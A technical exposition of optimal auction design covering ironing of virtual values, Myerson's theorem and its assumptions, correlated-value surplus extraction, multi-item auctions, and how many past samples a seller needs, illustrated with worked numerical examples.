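The payment formula gives a bidder's average payment over the random tie-break. So that losers pay nothing, the seller can divide this average by the bidder's probability of winning and charge the result only if the bidder wins.

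### Two bidders with values 3, 4 and 8

With two such bidders, a bidder with value 8 beats anyone with a lower value, and a coin toss decides every other case, including a value of 3 against a value of 4. A bidder with value 3 or 4 wins with probability 1/3, and a bidder with value 8 wins with probability 5/6.

Against a rival with value 3 or 4, a bidder with value 3 or 4 wins half the time and pays 3 when they win, the lowest report that gives this chance. A bidder with value 8 always wins against the same rival. By reporting 4, they could win half the time at a price of 3, for an expected gain of (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5, so the seller can charge them at most 8 − 2.5 = 5.5. If both bidders have value 8, the winner pays 8.

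The price is 5.5, halfway between 3 and 8, because a report of 3 would win half the time and winning the other half requires a report of 8. With two low-value rivals instead of one, a report of 3 would win only a third of the time, and the winner would pay 3/3 + 2 × 8/3, or about 6.33. Hartline and Roughgarden derive mixed prices of this kind for auctions of several identical items.

The table compares these prices with two alternatives. In the middle column, the bidder with the higher value always wins, and the seller charges the highest prices that still give bidders no reason to misreport their values.

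| The two values | Probability | Second-price auction | Higher value wins, highest honest prices | Optimal auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1/9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 2/9 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 and 4 | 1/9 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 and 8 | 2/9 | 3 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 and 8 | 2/9 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 8 and 8 | 1/9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Expected revenue | | 35/9 | 41/9 | 42/9 |

The optimal auction earns 42/9, or about 4.67, and ironed virtual values give the same answer. With probability 5/9, at least one bidder has value 8, and the winner's ironed virtual value is 8. Otherwise it is 0.5. Expected revenue is therefore 5/9 × 8 + 4/9 × 0.5 = 42/9.

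A second-price auction without a reserve earns 35/9, or about 3.89, and the best reserve price, 8, raises this to 40/9. Most of the gap between 35/9 and the ironed auction's 42/9 comes from the payment rule rather than ironing. When only three reports are possible, several payment rules keep bidders honest without changing who wins, and some charge more than the second-price rule. The highest such prices bring revenue to 41/9. Ironing, which treats 3 and 4 alike, adds the last 1/9.

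The average of the highest un-ironed virtual value is 43/9, which no truthful auction can earn. The figures 41/9, 42/9 and 43/9 differ only because of the cases where one bidder's value is 3 and the other's is 4. The winner's virtual value is 0 if the bidder with value 4 wins and 1 if the bidder with value 3 wins, but bidders stop being honest if the lower value always wins. Tossing a coin gives an average of 0.5, and the seller can't favor the bidder with value 3 any further while keeping bids truthful.

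The table also shows where the extra 1/9 comes from. Compared with the middle column, the seller earns slightly less in three rows by treating 4 as no better than 3. But when a bidder with value 8 faces one with value 3, the price rises from 3.5 to 5.5, because the bidder with value 8 can no longer guarantee a win by pretending to have value 4.

Ties can be broken without the coin toss. Chawla and colleagues allow any consistent rule, such as always favoring bidder 1. Bidder 1 then pays 3 whenever bidder 2's value is below 8. Bidder 2 wins only when its value is 8 and bidder 1's is lower, and pays 8. Expected revenue is still 42/9, though the auction no longer treats the bidders equally.

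### Pooling neighbors and rounding down

For a finite list of values, a seller can iron the virtual values without drawing anything, using a method known in statistics as pooling adjacent violators. The seller lists the virtual values in order, from the lowest value to the highest. Wherever a virtual value is lower than the one before it, the seller pools the two and replaces both with their probability-weighted average, repeating this until the virtual values never fall. In the example, 1, 0, 8 becomes 0.5, 0.5, 8 after one step.

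Sometimes a pool has to grow to include another value. If the values 5, 6, 7 and 16 are equally likely, their virtual values are 2, 4, −2 and 16. Pooling the 4 and the −2 gives an average of 1, which is lower than the 2 before it, so the first three values have to share the average of 2, 4 and −2, about 1.33.

Cai and Saxena's algorithm starts from the highest value instead. It considers every stretch of values that ends at the highest value not yet ironed, picks the one with the highest average virtual value and assigns that average to the whole stretch. It then repeats this for the values that remain. With 3, 4 and 8, the stretches ending at 8 average 8, 4 and 3, so 8 is not pooled. The stretches ending at 4 average 0 and 0.5, so 4 and 3 form a pool. The ironed virtual values can't fall as the value rises, because if a lower stretch had a higher average than the one above it, joining the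 two would have given a higher average than the upper stretch alone, and the algorithm would have chosen the longer stretch. The same pools reappear as flows between neighboring values in the dual problems that bound revenue with several items.

In terms of bids, ironing rounds values down. The seller treats a report of 4 as a report of 3 and runs the auction on the rounded values. After rounding, a bidder has value 3 with probability 2/3 and value 8 with probability 1/3. The ordinary virtual value of 3 is now

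3 − 5 × (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5,

which is exactly the ironed virtual value. The rounded distribution is regular, and its revenue curve is the hull of the original one.

The seller could equally well not ask whether a bidder's value is 3 or 4. When all bidders share one distribution, Hartline and Roughgarden describe the result as an auction that accepts only certain bids and breaks ties at random. In the example, the permitted bids would be 3 and 8. The seller earns more by committing to ignore the difference between 3 and 4, even though bidders would be willing to reveal it under other rules.

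In some problems the best rule doesn't depend on the bidders' values. Hartline and Roughgarden study a designer who wants to maximize the bidders' total gain when payments are pure waste, such as time spent waiting or computing effort. The virtual value is then replaced by (1 − F(v))/f(v), which is 1 − v for a value uniform on [0,1]. This falls over the whole range, so ironing levels it to its average of 1/2, and the best rule is a free lottery. With two bidders, the lottery produces an average gain of 1/2, while a second-price auction produces only 1/3, because 1/3 of the 2/3 in value it creates is wasted in payments. The uniform distribution is regular when the goal is revenue, so the need for ironing depends on the goal as well as the distribution.

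### Markets with two kinds of buyer

*Reduced Forms* (2026) describes the conditions for selling to the highest virtual value as mild, and many textbook distributions satisfy them. According to Cai, distributions with more than one peak or with very heavy tails don't. Multiple peaks arise naturally when a market mixes two groups of buyers that the seller can't tell apart, such as households and businesses.

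Hartline uses an example in which a buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 3 with probability 3/4 and uniform between 3 and 8 with probability 1/4. The virtual value is 2v − 4 up to 3 and 2v − 8 above it, so it drops from 2 to −2 as the value passes 3. It drops because the density of buyers falls from 1/4 to 1/20. A small price cut just above 3 attracts one-fifth as many new buyers as the same cut just below 3, but the seller loses as much revenue from buyers who would have bought anyway.

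The revenue curve has two humps. With a single buyer, a price of 4 earns 0.80 and mostly serves the high group, while a price of 2 earns 1.00 by also serving part of the low group. A price of 3 earns only 0.75. The hull replaces this dip with a straight line that touches the curve at prices of about 2.38 and 4.38. The line's slope, about 0.76, is the ironed virtual value for every value between those prices. This range is much wider than the one where the virtual value falls, because it also includes values on either side of 3 where the virtual value was rising.

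For two such bidders, the optimal auction has a reserve price of 2 and picks the winner at random if both values fall between 2.38 and 4.38. It earns about 1.764, compared with 1.750 for a second-price auction with the same reserve. Ironing therefore adds less than 1 percent to revenue, and most of the gain comes from the reserve price.

With an irregular distribution, the best reserve for a second-price auction can depend on the number of bidders, which never happens with a regular one. In Hartline's example, the best reserve is 2 for up to 17 bidders and 4 for 18 or more. With many bidders, the reserve matters mainly in the rare cases when few values are high, and the dip around 3 then matters more than the second hump. The optimal auction's reserve is 2 for any number of bidders, because the lottery compensates for the dip.

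If the seller could tell which group a buyer belongs to, ironing would be unnecessary, because each group's values are uniformly distributed and a uniform distribution is regular. The best price would be 1.5 for the low group and 4 for the high group, and expected revenue from a single buyer would rise from 1.00 to about 1.36.

Heavy tails cause irregularity in a different way. Suppose a price p of at least 1 sells with probability 1/√p. A buyer with value v then has virtual value −v, which falls as v rises, and expected revenue is √p, which grows without limit as the price rises. To make the optimal price finite, suppose every value above 100 is replaced by 100. Ten percent of buyers then have a value of 100. Their virtual value is 100, and ironing gives everyone else −10. The seller should therefore charge 100, which excludes nine buyers in ten.

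### Ironing is not smoothing

A seller who estimates a distribution from data will usually find that the estimated virtual value goes up and down, and some of these movements are noise. Ironing removes every fall in order to find the best truthful auction for the distribution it is given. This differs from smoothing, which tries to recover the true distribution from imperfect data. Hartline's two-group market needs ironing even if the seller knows the distribution exactly, and smoothing that distribution until the virtual value stopped falling would misrepresent the market.

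Ironing also does not correct a bad estimate of the distribution. Suppose that 3, 4 and 8 are three past values drawn from a uniform distribution on [0,10], and that the seller treats them as the whole distribution. The ironed virtual values are still 0.5, 0.5 and 8, so the seller is willing to sell at 3. Under the uniform distribution, the true virtual values are −4, −2 and 6, and the best reserve price is 5. Ironing removes the false drop in virtual value between 3 and 4, but it leaves a much larger error, because the virtual values at both points are still too high.

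Ironing lets a seller calculate virtual values without estimating a density. The formula for the virtual value divides by the density, but Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, point out that nobody can estimate a density accurately from samples in general. The probability of sale at each price is much easier to estimate. The revenue curve requires only prices and these probabilities, so a seller can plot it from sorted samples, take its hull and read off the slopes. How close the resulting auction comes to the optimum depends on the number of samples and on how the seller handles rare, very high values.

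## What the optimality theorem assumes and where it stops

Myerson's theorem assumes that bidders are risk neutral, can pay what they bid and do not collude, and that each bidder has a private value that is a single number and independent of the other bidders' values. It also assumes that the seller knows the value distributions, though in practice sellers have to estimate them. If one of these conditions fails, a different auction may earn more. There is no general formula for the best auction when bidders have a separate value for each of several items.

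### Correlated values and side bets

Values are correlated if learning one bidder's value changes the probabilities for another's. In Myerson's example, each of two bidders values the item at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and they differ with probability 1/3. A bidder who knows their own value therefore believes the rival has the same value with probability 2/3.

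A seller who ignored the correlation would see only that each value is 10 or 100 with equal probability. The virtual value of 10 would be 10 − 90 = −80, so the seller would set a reserve price of 100 and earn 66⅔. On average, the item is worth 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 10 = 70 to the bidder who values it most. No auction can earn more than this expected surplus if bidders are free to stay away. Myerson describes an auction that earns all of it:

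- If both bidders report 100, one of them, chosen at random, buys the item for 100.
- If only one reports 100, that bidder buys the item for 100. The other pays 30 and gets nothing.
- If both report 10, one of them, chosen at random, gets the item and 5 in cash. The other gets 15 in cash.

The seller combines a sale at the winner's full value with a side bet. Anyone who reports 10 must accept a bet that pays 15 if the rival also reports 10 and costs 30 if the rival reports 100. For an honest bidder with value 10, the bet is worth 2/3 × 15 − 1/3 × 30 = 0. For a bidder with value 100 who reports 10, it is worth 1/3 × 15 − 2/3 × 30 = −15. Without the bet, that lie would gain 15, because one time in six the bidder would get an item worth 100 for 10. The bet cancels this gain, so the seller keeps the whole surplus.

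The bet would not work with independent values, because a bidder could infer nothing about the rival's value from their own. It would therefore be worth the same to a liar as to an honest bidder.

Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out in general when a seller can earn as much as if they knew every bidder's value. One way to do it is to run a second-price auction and charge each bidder a fee that depends only on the rival's report. In Myerson's example, a bidder with value 100 expects to gain 30 from the second-price auction, and a bidder with value 10 expects to gain nothing. Let the fee be z₁₀ if the rival reports 10 and z₁₀₀ if the rival reports 100. The fees cancel both expected gains if

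(2/3)z₁₀ + (1/3)z₁₀₀ = 0 and (1/3)z₁₀ + (2/3)z₁₀₀ = 30.

The solution is z₁₀ = −30 and z₁₀₀ = 60, so the seller pays a bidder 30 if the rival reports 10 and charges 60 if the rival reports 100. The auction earns 40 and the fees add 30, for a total of 70. Bidders can't affect their own fees, so honest bidding is still a dominant strategy.

With more possible values, there is one equation for each value a bidder might have. Suitable fees always exist if the bidder's beliefs about the rivals are linearly independent across these values, meaning that the beliefs held at one value are never a weighted combination of those held at the others. *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992) treats a continuous range of values. In that setting, the seller offers several fee schedules and tries to design them so that each bidder's cheapest schedule costs exactly what that bidder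 expects to gain.

### Objections to the bets

When correlation is weak, the bets must be very large. If bidders expect the rival to have the same value 51 percent of the time instead of 67 percent, the seller must pay a bidder about 1,080 when the rival reports 10 and charge about 1,125 when the rival reports 100, though the item is worth at most 100. In theory, the seller earns about 77 this way. At exactly 50 percent, the values are independent, the equations have no solution, and the seller can earn at most 75.

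Bidders may be unwilling to take such bets or unable to pay when they lose. The bets satisfy individual rationality only on average, since a bidder with value 10 in Myerson's auction loses 30 whenever the rival's value is 100. Myerson shows that if the seller can never pay money to bidders, the maximum falls to 66⅔, the amount the seller earns by ignoring the correlation. His auction also has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10 and the seller gives away the item and 20 in cash. He notes that other optimal auctions avoid this problem.

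Brooks and Du (2021) add that the seller may not know exactly how the bidders' information is correlated, and that the resulting auction may be too complicated for bidders to use. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, trace the result to assumptions about beliefs. The bets work because a bidder's beliefs about rivals reveal the bidder's own value. If a bidder with value 10 and a bidder with value 100 could hold the same beliefs, any bet would be worth the same to both, so the seller could not use it to tell them apart.

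### When rivals know something about the item

Suppose the item is worth the same to both bidders, the average of two independent signals uniform on [0,1], and each bidder sees one signal. A bidder with signal 0.2 estimates that the item is worth 0.35. If both bid their estimates in a second-price auction, this bidder wins only when the rival's signal is below 0.2. In those cases the item is worth 0.15 on average but the price averages 0.30, an overpayment that economists call the winner's curse.

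Myerson's model allows a limited form of this dependence, in which learning a rival's estimate shifts everyone else's valuation by an amount that depends only on that estimate. The winner then pays what the item would have been worth to them if their own report had been just high enough to win. In the example, this price is the rival's signal if the higher signal wins. A winner with signal 0.2 pays 0.10 on average and now gains 0.05 on average.

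The seller has to know the size of these shifts because they appear in the payment formula. If the seller gets them wrong, bidders may have a reason to lie, whereas a mistake about the value distributions lowers revenue but gives bidders no reason to lie. kcb also points out that models in which bidders share a common value do not generally have this additive form. If the item were worth the product of the two bidders' signals, for instance, a rival's signal would affect a bidder's estimate more when the bidder's own signal was high.

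### Risk aversion, budgets and collusion

Suppose that two bidders have independent values uniform on [0,1] but are risk averse, so that a gain of g gives them satisfaction √g. In a first-price auction without a reserve, each bids two-thirds of their value. To check this, suppose a bidder with value v bids as if their value were r. They win with probability r, so their expected satisfaction is r√(v − 2r/3), which is largest at r = v. The higher value averages 2/3, so revenue averages 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.444. Risk-averse bidders bid more to reduce the chance of losing. In Myerson's auction they still bid their true values, so it still earns 0.417, less than the first-price auction, and is no longer optimal.

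Budgets lower revenue. If the bidders are risk neutral but neither can pay more than 0.5, everyone with a value above 0.5 bids 0.5 in Myerson's auction, and its revenue drops to 0.375. First-price and second-price auctions without a reserve no longer earn the same amount. The first-price auction still earns 0.333, because no one bids more than 0.5 in it even without a budget, but the second-price auction earns only 0.292, because its price can't rise above 0.5. If the seller doesn't know the budgets, each bidder has a private budget as well as a private value, and Myerson's method no longer applies.

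Now suppose the bidders have no budget limits but agree that the one with the lower value will stay out. Myerson's auction again earns 0.375, since the winner pays only the reserve of 0.5. The seller in effect faces one buyer, whose value is the higher of the two and exceeds a price p with probability 1 − p². The best price is 0.577, which earns 0.385.

Chawla and colleagues suggest offering fixed prices to one buyer after another, partly because this makes collusion harder. In their example, two people have values for a hotel room that are uniformly distributed between $100 and $200. Offering it to one for $150, then to the other for $100 if the first declines, earns $125 on average, compared with $133 from the optimal auction. A buyer can help the other only by turning down an offer worth accepting, and loses by doing so unless the other can compensate them.

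### Any number of winners, one number per bidder

The proof of optimality treats each bidder separately, so Myerson's method also works with more than one item, as long as each bidder has a single value for being served. The seller compares the groups of bidders that can be served together and picks the one with the highest total ironed virtual value, after subtracting any cost of serving that group.

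For example, suppose a seller has two broadcasting licenses. Bidder A wants both licenses or nothing, and has a value uniform on [0,2]. Bidder B wants only the first license and bidder C only the second, and their values are uniform on [0,1]. If the three values are 1.4, 0.7 and 0.8, the virtual values are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. B and C win because their virtual values total 1.0, which is more than A's 0.8. B needed a virtual value of at least 0.2 to win, which corresponds to a value of 0.6, so B pays 0.6. C needed a virtual value of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a value of 0.7, so C pays 0.7.

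This rule also has to be monotone. To see that it is, fix the other reports and suppose that bidder i's ironed virtual value rises from w to w′. Let x and x′ be i's chances of winning before and after the rise, and let G and G′ be the virtual surplus from everyone else. The seller picks the best allocation both times, so

wx + G ≥ wx′ + G′ and w′x′ + G′ ≥ w′x + G.

Adding the two inequalities gives (w′ − w)(x′ − x) ≥ 0, so x′ is at least x. If i's value rises but the ironed virtual value stays the same, i's chance of winning also stays the same, provided the tie-breaking rule ignores differences in value within an ironed stretch.

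With many bidders and overlapping demands, finding the best group can take too long, so a seller may settle for a nearly best one. If each choice can fall short of the best by up to δ, the same steps give only (w′ − w)(x′ − x) ≥ −2δ, so a bidder whose virtual value rises slightly could go from winning to losing.

Suppose the seller can serve either bidders 1, 2 and 3, with virtual values 10, 2 and 2, or bidders 4 and 5, with virtual values 7.4 and 6.5. To speed up the search, the seller rounds every virtual value down to a whole number of tenths of the highest one and scores each group by its total number of tenths. The first group scores 10 + 2 + 2 = 14 and beats the second, which scores 7 + 6 = 13. If bidder 1's virtual value rises to 10.1, a tenth of it is 1.01, so bidders 2 and 3 now count for only 1 each. The first group then scores 12 and loses to the second, which still scores 13.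 The chosen group's total virtual value is within 2 percent of the best, but bidder 1 loses by reporting a higher value, so no payment rule can make truthful reporting optimal for every bidder under this allocation rule.

### One buyer and two items

The method fails once a bidder has a separate value for each item. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (2026) describes one buyer and two items as the smallest problem of this kind. Suppose the two values are independent and uniform on [0,1], and the buyer values the pair at their sum. Selling each item separately for 0.5 earns 0.25 per item on average, or 0.5 in total. Selling them only as a bundle, at a price p of at most 1, earns p(1 − p²/2) on average, which reaches its maximum of about 0.544 at p = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816.

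The optimal mechanism offers either item for 2/3, or both for (4 − √2)/3 (about 0.862), and earns 0.549. In *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items*, Hart and Nisan (2012) credit the finding that neither separate sale nor bundling is optimal here to Manelli and Vincent's 2006 paper, *Bundling as an Optimal Selling Mechanism for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*.

Bundling helps because the sum of two values is more predictable than either value alone. The best bundle price sells two-thirds of the time, while the best separate prices sell each item half the time. Also offering the items individually adds sales to buyers who care about only one. A buyer with values 0.75 and 0.05 would refuse the bundle at 0.816 but buy the first item for 0.667.

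Under the optimal prices, whether the first item sells depends on the buyer's value for the second. A buyer with values 0.6 and 0.3 buys both items, while a buyer with values 0.6 and 0.1 buys nothing. A virtual value calculated from the first item's value alone could not produce this result.

Hart and Nisan's other examples, in which the two values are again independent and have the same distribution, show how much the best mechanism varies:

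| Possible values of each item | Sold separately | Best bundle price | Optimum | Optimal offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Each item for 1 |
| 1 or 2, equally likely | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 | Both for 3 |
| 0, 1 or 2, equally likely | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.44 | Either for 2, both for 3 |
| 1, 2 or 4, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.22 | 3.39 | A half chance of either for 1, both for 4 |
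| Uniform on [0,1] | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.549 | Either for 0.667, both for 0.862 |

The lottery in the fourth row earns money from buyers who value one item at 1 and the other at 2, and so won't pay 4 for both. If the seller offered a single item outright for 2, buyers with values 1 and 4 would choose it over the bundle, because they would gain 2 instead of 1. Paying 1 for a half chance at the item gives them an expected gain of 1, the same as the bundle, so they still buy the bundle. A seller with one item and one buyer never needs such a lottery.

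The one-buyer problem does have an explicit solution for some families of distributions. *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions* (2014) gives a rule for m items with values uniform on [0,1]. The seller prices each bundle of r items so that a buyer interested only in those items would buy at least one of them with probability r/(m + 1). The rule gives the familiar price of 1/2 for one item and the prices above for two. The paper proves that the rule is optimal for up to six items.

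Changing the range of the uniform distribution can change the form of the solution. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Two Items to a Single Buyer* (Thirumulanathan, Sundaresan and Narahari, 2016) solves the two-item problem for uniform values on any two intervals and finds eight possible menu structures. For example, the seller offers only the bundle if the lowest possible values for both items are high.

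Simple prices can still come fairly close to the optimal revenue. Hart and Nisan prove that selling two independent items separately earns at least 73 percent of it when the items have the same value distribution. *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for any number of independent items, the better of selling them separately and selling them as one bundle earns at least a fixed fraction of the optimal revenue.

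### Why there is no general formula

With one item, a bidder's possible values lie on a line, so there is only one way to calculate the bidder's gain, which is to add up the chances of winning at all lower values. The virtual value follows from this sum. With two items, a bidder's values are a point in a square. Honest bidding requires the gain to grow at rate x₁ as the first value rises and at rate x₂ as the second rises, where x₁ and x₂ are the chances of getting each item. The values can rise from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) along many routes, and the gain must add up to the same total along all of them. Changing who gets the first item therefore restricts how the seller can allocate the second.

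An and Du (2026) describe the difference in terms of monotonicity in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. A monotone allocation rule is enough when each bidder has one number, but when each has several, the rule must satisfy cyclic monotonicity. This is a condition on every possible cycle of misreports, and it rarely leads to explicit formulas.

Each way of adding up the gains also produces its own virtual values. Any of them gives the correct revenue for an auction that gives bidders no reason to lie. But if the seller gives each item to the bidder with the highest virtual value for it, bidders usually do have a reason to lie. To avoid this, the seller would need virtual values that account for the most tempting lies, and those lies depend on the auction itself. With several bidders, the seller also can't choose each bidder's menu separately without sometimes promising the same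 item to two of them.

### What is known for several bidders

*On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction* (Yao, 2016) gives exact formulas for the maximum revenue with two items and any number of bidders, when all values are drawn independently from the same distribution on two numbers, a and b. The formulas show that requiring DSIC instead of BIC can reduce revenue, which never happens with a single item and independent values.

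With two bidders, two items and values that are 1 or 2 with equal probability, selling the items separately earns 3, and selling them as a bundle at the best price earns about 2.81. The best DSIC auction earns 3.125 and the best BIC auction earns 3.1875, 2 percent more. The difference comes from cases where both bidders value one item at 2 and the other at 1. If the seller sells the less valued item for 1 to a bidder chosen at random, someone who values both items at 2 has a reason to report only 1 for one of them.

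Suppose this bidder reports 2 and 1. The bidder gains 1/2 on average from this lie if the rival's values are also 2 and 1, but nothing if they are 1 and 2, because the rival then gets the second item. Reporting 1 and 2 reverses these gains. A DSIC auction has to leave the bidder a gain of 1/2 against either rival, which cancels all the revenue from the extra sales. A BIC auction only has to match each lie's average gain over the rival's values, so a gain of 1/4 against either rival is enough. Yao proves that for values of this kind, the maximum DSIC and BIC revenues are equal only when selling the items separately is optimal.

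*Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (Mertzanidis and Terzoglou, 2025) extends the two-value case to any number of bidders and items under BIC, and *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) does the same under DSIC. The DSIC solution again reduces each bidder to one number, the count of items that only that bidder values highly. Bidders with higher counts have priority, and Myerson's method, applied to the counts, determines whether to sell the items that nobody values highly.

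This approach does not work for longer lists of possible values. Liu and colleagues prove that if the number of possible values can grow, finding the best DSIC auction is #P-hard, even with one buyer or with two items. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. For two items, the best BIC revenue is much easier to compute.

*Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (Okada and Mikami, 2026) gives the first explicit optimal auction for several bidders and several items whose continuous values are all independent and follow the same distribution. The paper has a computer-checked proof that this is the best DSIC auction when values are uniform between c and c + 1 and c is at least 91/15, or about 6.07. Each bidder can buy both items for the rival's total value, or one item for the rival's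 value for it plus 1/3. The bundle also has a reserve price just above its lowest possible value.

For values between 10 and 11, this auction earns 20.786, compared with 20.667 from selling the items separately by Myerson's auction and 20.767 from auctioning them as a bundle. For values between 0 and 1, the best auction for two bidders and two items is still unknown. Okada and Mikami cite computations that place its revenue between about 0.88 and 0.89.

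## How many past values are needed to set the auction

Myerson assumes that the seller knows every bidder's value distribution, but a real seller has records of past sales instead. Cole and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, asked how many records are enough. In their model, the seller has m past values, called samples, from each of n bidders' distributions, uses them to choose a DSIC auction, and runs it on new values drawn from the same distributions. The sample complexity is the smallest m at which this auction earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of what Myerson's auction would earn with known distributions. The model assumes that the samples are true values, but sellers often have only bids, which can be lower.

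No number of samples is enough for every distribution. Suppose a value is M² with probability 1/M and zero otherwise. A price of M² earns M on average. But if M is much larger than the number of samples, the samples will probably all be zero and the seller must guess M. The theorems therefore cover distributions that are regular, have a monotone hazard rate or have values in a known range.

### Why estimating the density is fragile

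Because the virtual value formula divides by the density, an error in the estimated density can badly distort the virtual value. Suppose 100 samples come from a uniform distribution on [0,1], and the seller estimates the density at 0.6 by counting the samples between 0.575 and 0.625. The average count is five, but counts of three or seven are common. The true virtual value at 0.6 is 0.2. Even if the seller knows that 1 − F(0.6) is 0.4, three samples give a density of 0.6 and a virtual value of −0.07, while seven give a density of 1.4 and a virtual value of 0.31. A wider interval would contain more samples but would average out any real change in the density.

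Estimating the revenue curve avoids this problem because it requires only the probability of a sale at each price. The share of the 100 samples above 0.6 is typically within 0.05 of the true 0.4, so the estimated revenue from a price of 0.6 is typically within 0.03 of the true 0.24.

The slopes of the estimated curve still don't match the true virtual values at every point. Cole and Roughgarden note that a virtual value can change arbitrarily fast where the density does, even with a monotone hazard rate. They prove a weaker but sufficient result that, except among the highest values, the estimated virtual value at a quantile q lies between the true virtual values at two nearby quantiles, up to a small error.

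### The empirical Myerson auction

The empirical Myerson auction treats the samples as if they were the whole distribution. Cole and Roughgarden's version works as follows for each bidder:

1. Sort the m samples from highest to lowest and give the jth one the quantile (2j − 1)/2m.
2. Discard a few of the highest samples.
3. For each remaining sample, plot its value times its quantile, which is the estimated revenue at that price. Add points with zero revenue at quantiles 0 and 1.
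4. Draw the concave hull. For a value between two neighboring samples, the ironed virtual value is the slope of the hull between them. A value above the highest remaining sample is its own virtual value.

The seller then runs Myerson's auction with these ironed virtual values.

Suppose the past values are 30, 5, 4.5, 4 and 2. Their quantiles are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the estimated revenues are 3.0, 1.5, 2.25, 2.8 and 1.8. If the seller skips the second step and keeps the 30, estimated revenue peaks at a price of 30. The hull slopes down from there, so every value below 30 has a negative ironed virtual value and the seller turns those bidders away. If the seller discards the 30, the peak moves to a price of 4, and bidders with values of 4 or more can win.

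The right choice depends on how common a value of 30 really is. If one buyer in ten has it, 30 is a good price. If only one in a hundred does, five samples will include a 30 about 5 percent of the time. The seller would then charge 30 and earn 0.30 on average, whereas a price of 4 would have earned about 2.8.

### High samples and how to discount them

More data does not always solve this problem. Guo and colleagues point out that for some regular distributions, a seller who picks the price that would have earned the most on the samples may never approach the optimum. For example, suppose a price p sells with probability 1/p if p is between 1 and 2, and with probability 1/(2(p − 1)) if it is higher. Any price from 1 to 2 earns 1 on average, and very high prices earn about 1/2. However large the number of samples m is, the highest sample exceeds m about 39 percent of the time. A price equal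 to that sample then seems to earn more than 1 on average, since one of the m sampled buyers would have paid it. The seller then chooses an extreme price and earns only about half the optimum.

One remedy, which Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden (2014), in *Making the Most of Your Samples*, call a guarded reserve, is to ignore any price that fewer than a set share of the samples would accept. The best share depends on the kind of distribution, so the seller has to know this in advance. Guo and colleagues avoid the need for this knowledge by discounting the whole empirical distribution. If a share q of the samples would accept a price, the seller assumes that the price sells with probability

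q − √(2q(1 − q)L/m) − 4L/m, where L = ln(2mn/δ),

or zero if this is negative. Here δ is the risk of failure that the seller is willing to accept.

With one bidder, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, L is about 10.6. The seller then assumes that a price acceptable to half the samples sells 38 percent of the time, that one acceptable to 10 percent sells 1.4 percent of the time, and that one acceptable to 8 percent never sells. A few stray high samples therefore can't affect the auction.

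The first part of the proof is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the discounted distribution does not overstate the chance of a sale at any price. When this holds, a theorem of Devanur, Huang and Psomas implies that the optimal auction for the discounted distribution earns at least as much from the real bidders as it would if that distribution were correct. With one buyer, this follows because the real buyer accepts the chosen price at least as often as the seller assumed.

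The second part shows that the discount reduces revenue only slightly. Guo and colleagues compare the true distribution with a copy discounted about twice as heavily, whose optimal revenue is a lower limit on what the seller earns. When the discount is based on enough samples, the two distributions are so close that telling them apart would take more data than measuring an auction's revenue to within about ε. Their optimal revenues therefore can't differ by much more than ε, because if they did, measuring revenue would tell the distributions apart with less data.

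### What a single past value is worth

If there is one buyer and the value distribution is regular, a seller with only one past value can use it as the price and earn at least half the optimal revenue on average. *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and colleagues, 2018) credits this result to Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan and gives their short proof.

Let R(q) be the revenue curve, and let R* be its highest point, at quantile q*. The quantile of a randomly drawn value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The expected revenue from using that value as the price is therefore

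∫₀¹ R(q) dq,

the area under the revenue curve. Because the distribution is regular, the curve is concave, so it never goes below the straight lines from (0, 0) to (q*, R*) and from there to (1, 0). These lines and the horizontal axis form a triangle with base 1 and height R*. Its area is R*/2, so the area under the curve is at least half the optimum.

For most familiar distributions, the seller earns more than half of the optimum. For a value uniform on [0,1], the area is 1/6 and the optimum is 1/4, so the seller earns two-thirds of the optimum. For an exponential distribution, the seller earns 68 percent.

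The result also follows from a 1996 theorem of Bulow and Klemperer. If bidders share a regular distribution, a second-price auction with one extra bidder and no reserve earns at least as much as the optimal auction without that bidder. With two bidders, each in effect faces a price equal to the other's value. Each contributes half the revenue, which is therefore at least half the single-buyer optimum.

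Huang and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for turning one sample into a price guarantees more than half the optimal revenue for every regular distribution. Two examples suggest why. If all values lie between 1 and 1.001, a price equal to the sample sells only half the time, and the seller would do better to charge slightly less. If a price p sells with probability 1/(p + 1), revenue is p/(p + 1), which rises with the price, so charging less than the sample lowers revenue. A monotone hazard rate rules out the second example, and charging a suitable fixed fraction of the sample then guarantees 58.9 percent of the optimum, though no deterministic rule can guarantee more than about 68 percent. Fu and colleagues beat one half for all regular distributions by choosing the price at random, but only by five billionths of the optimum.

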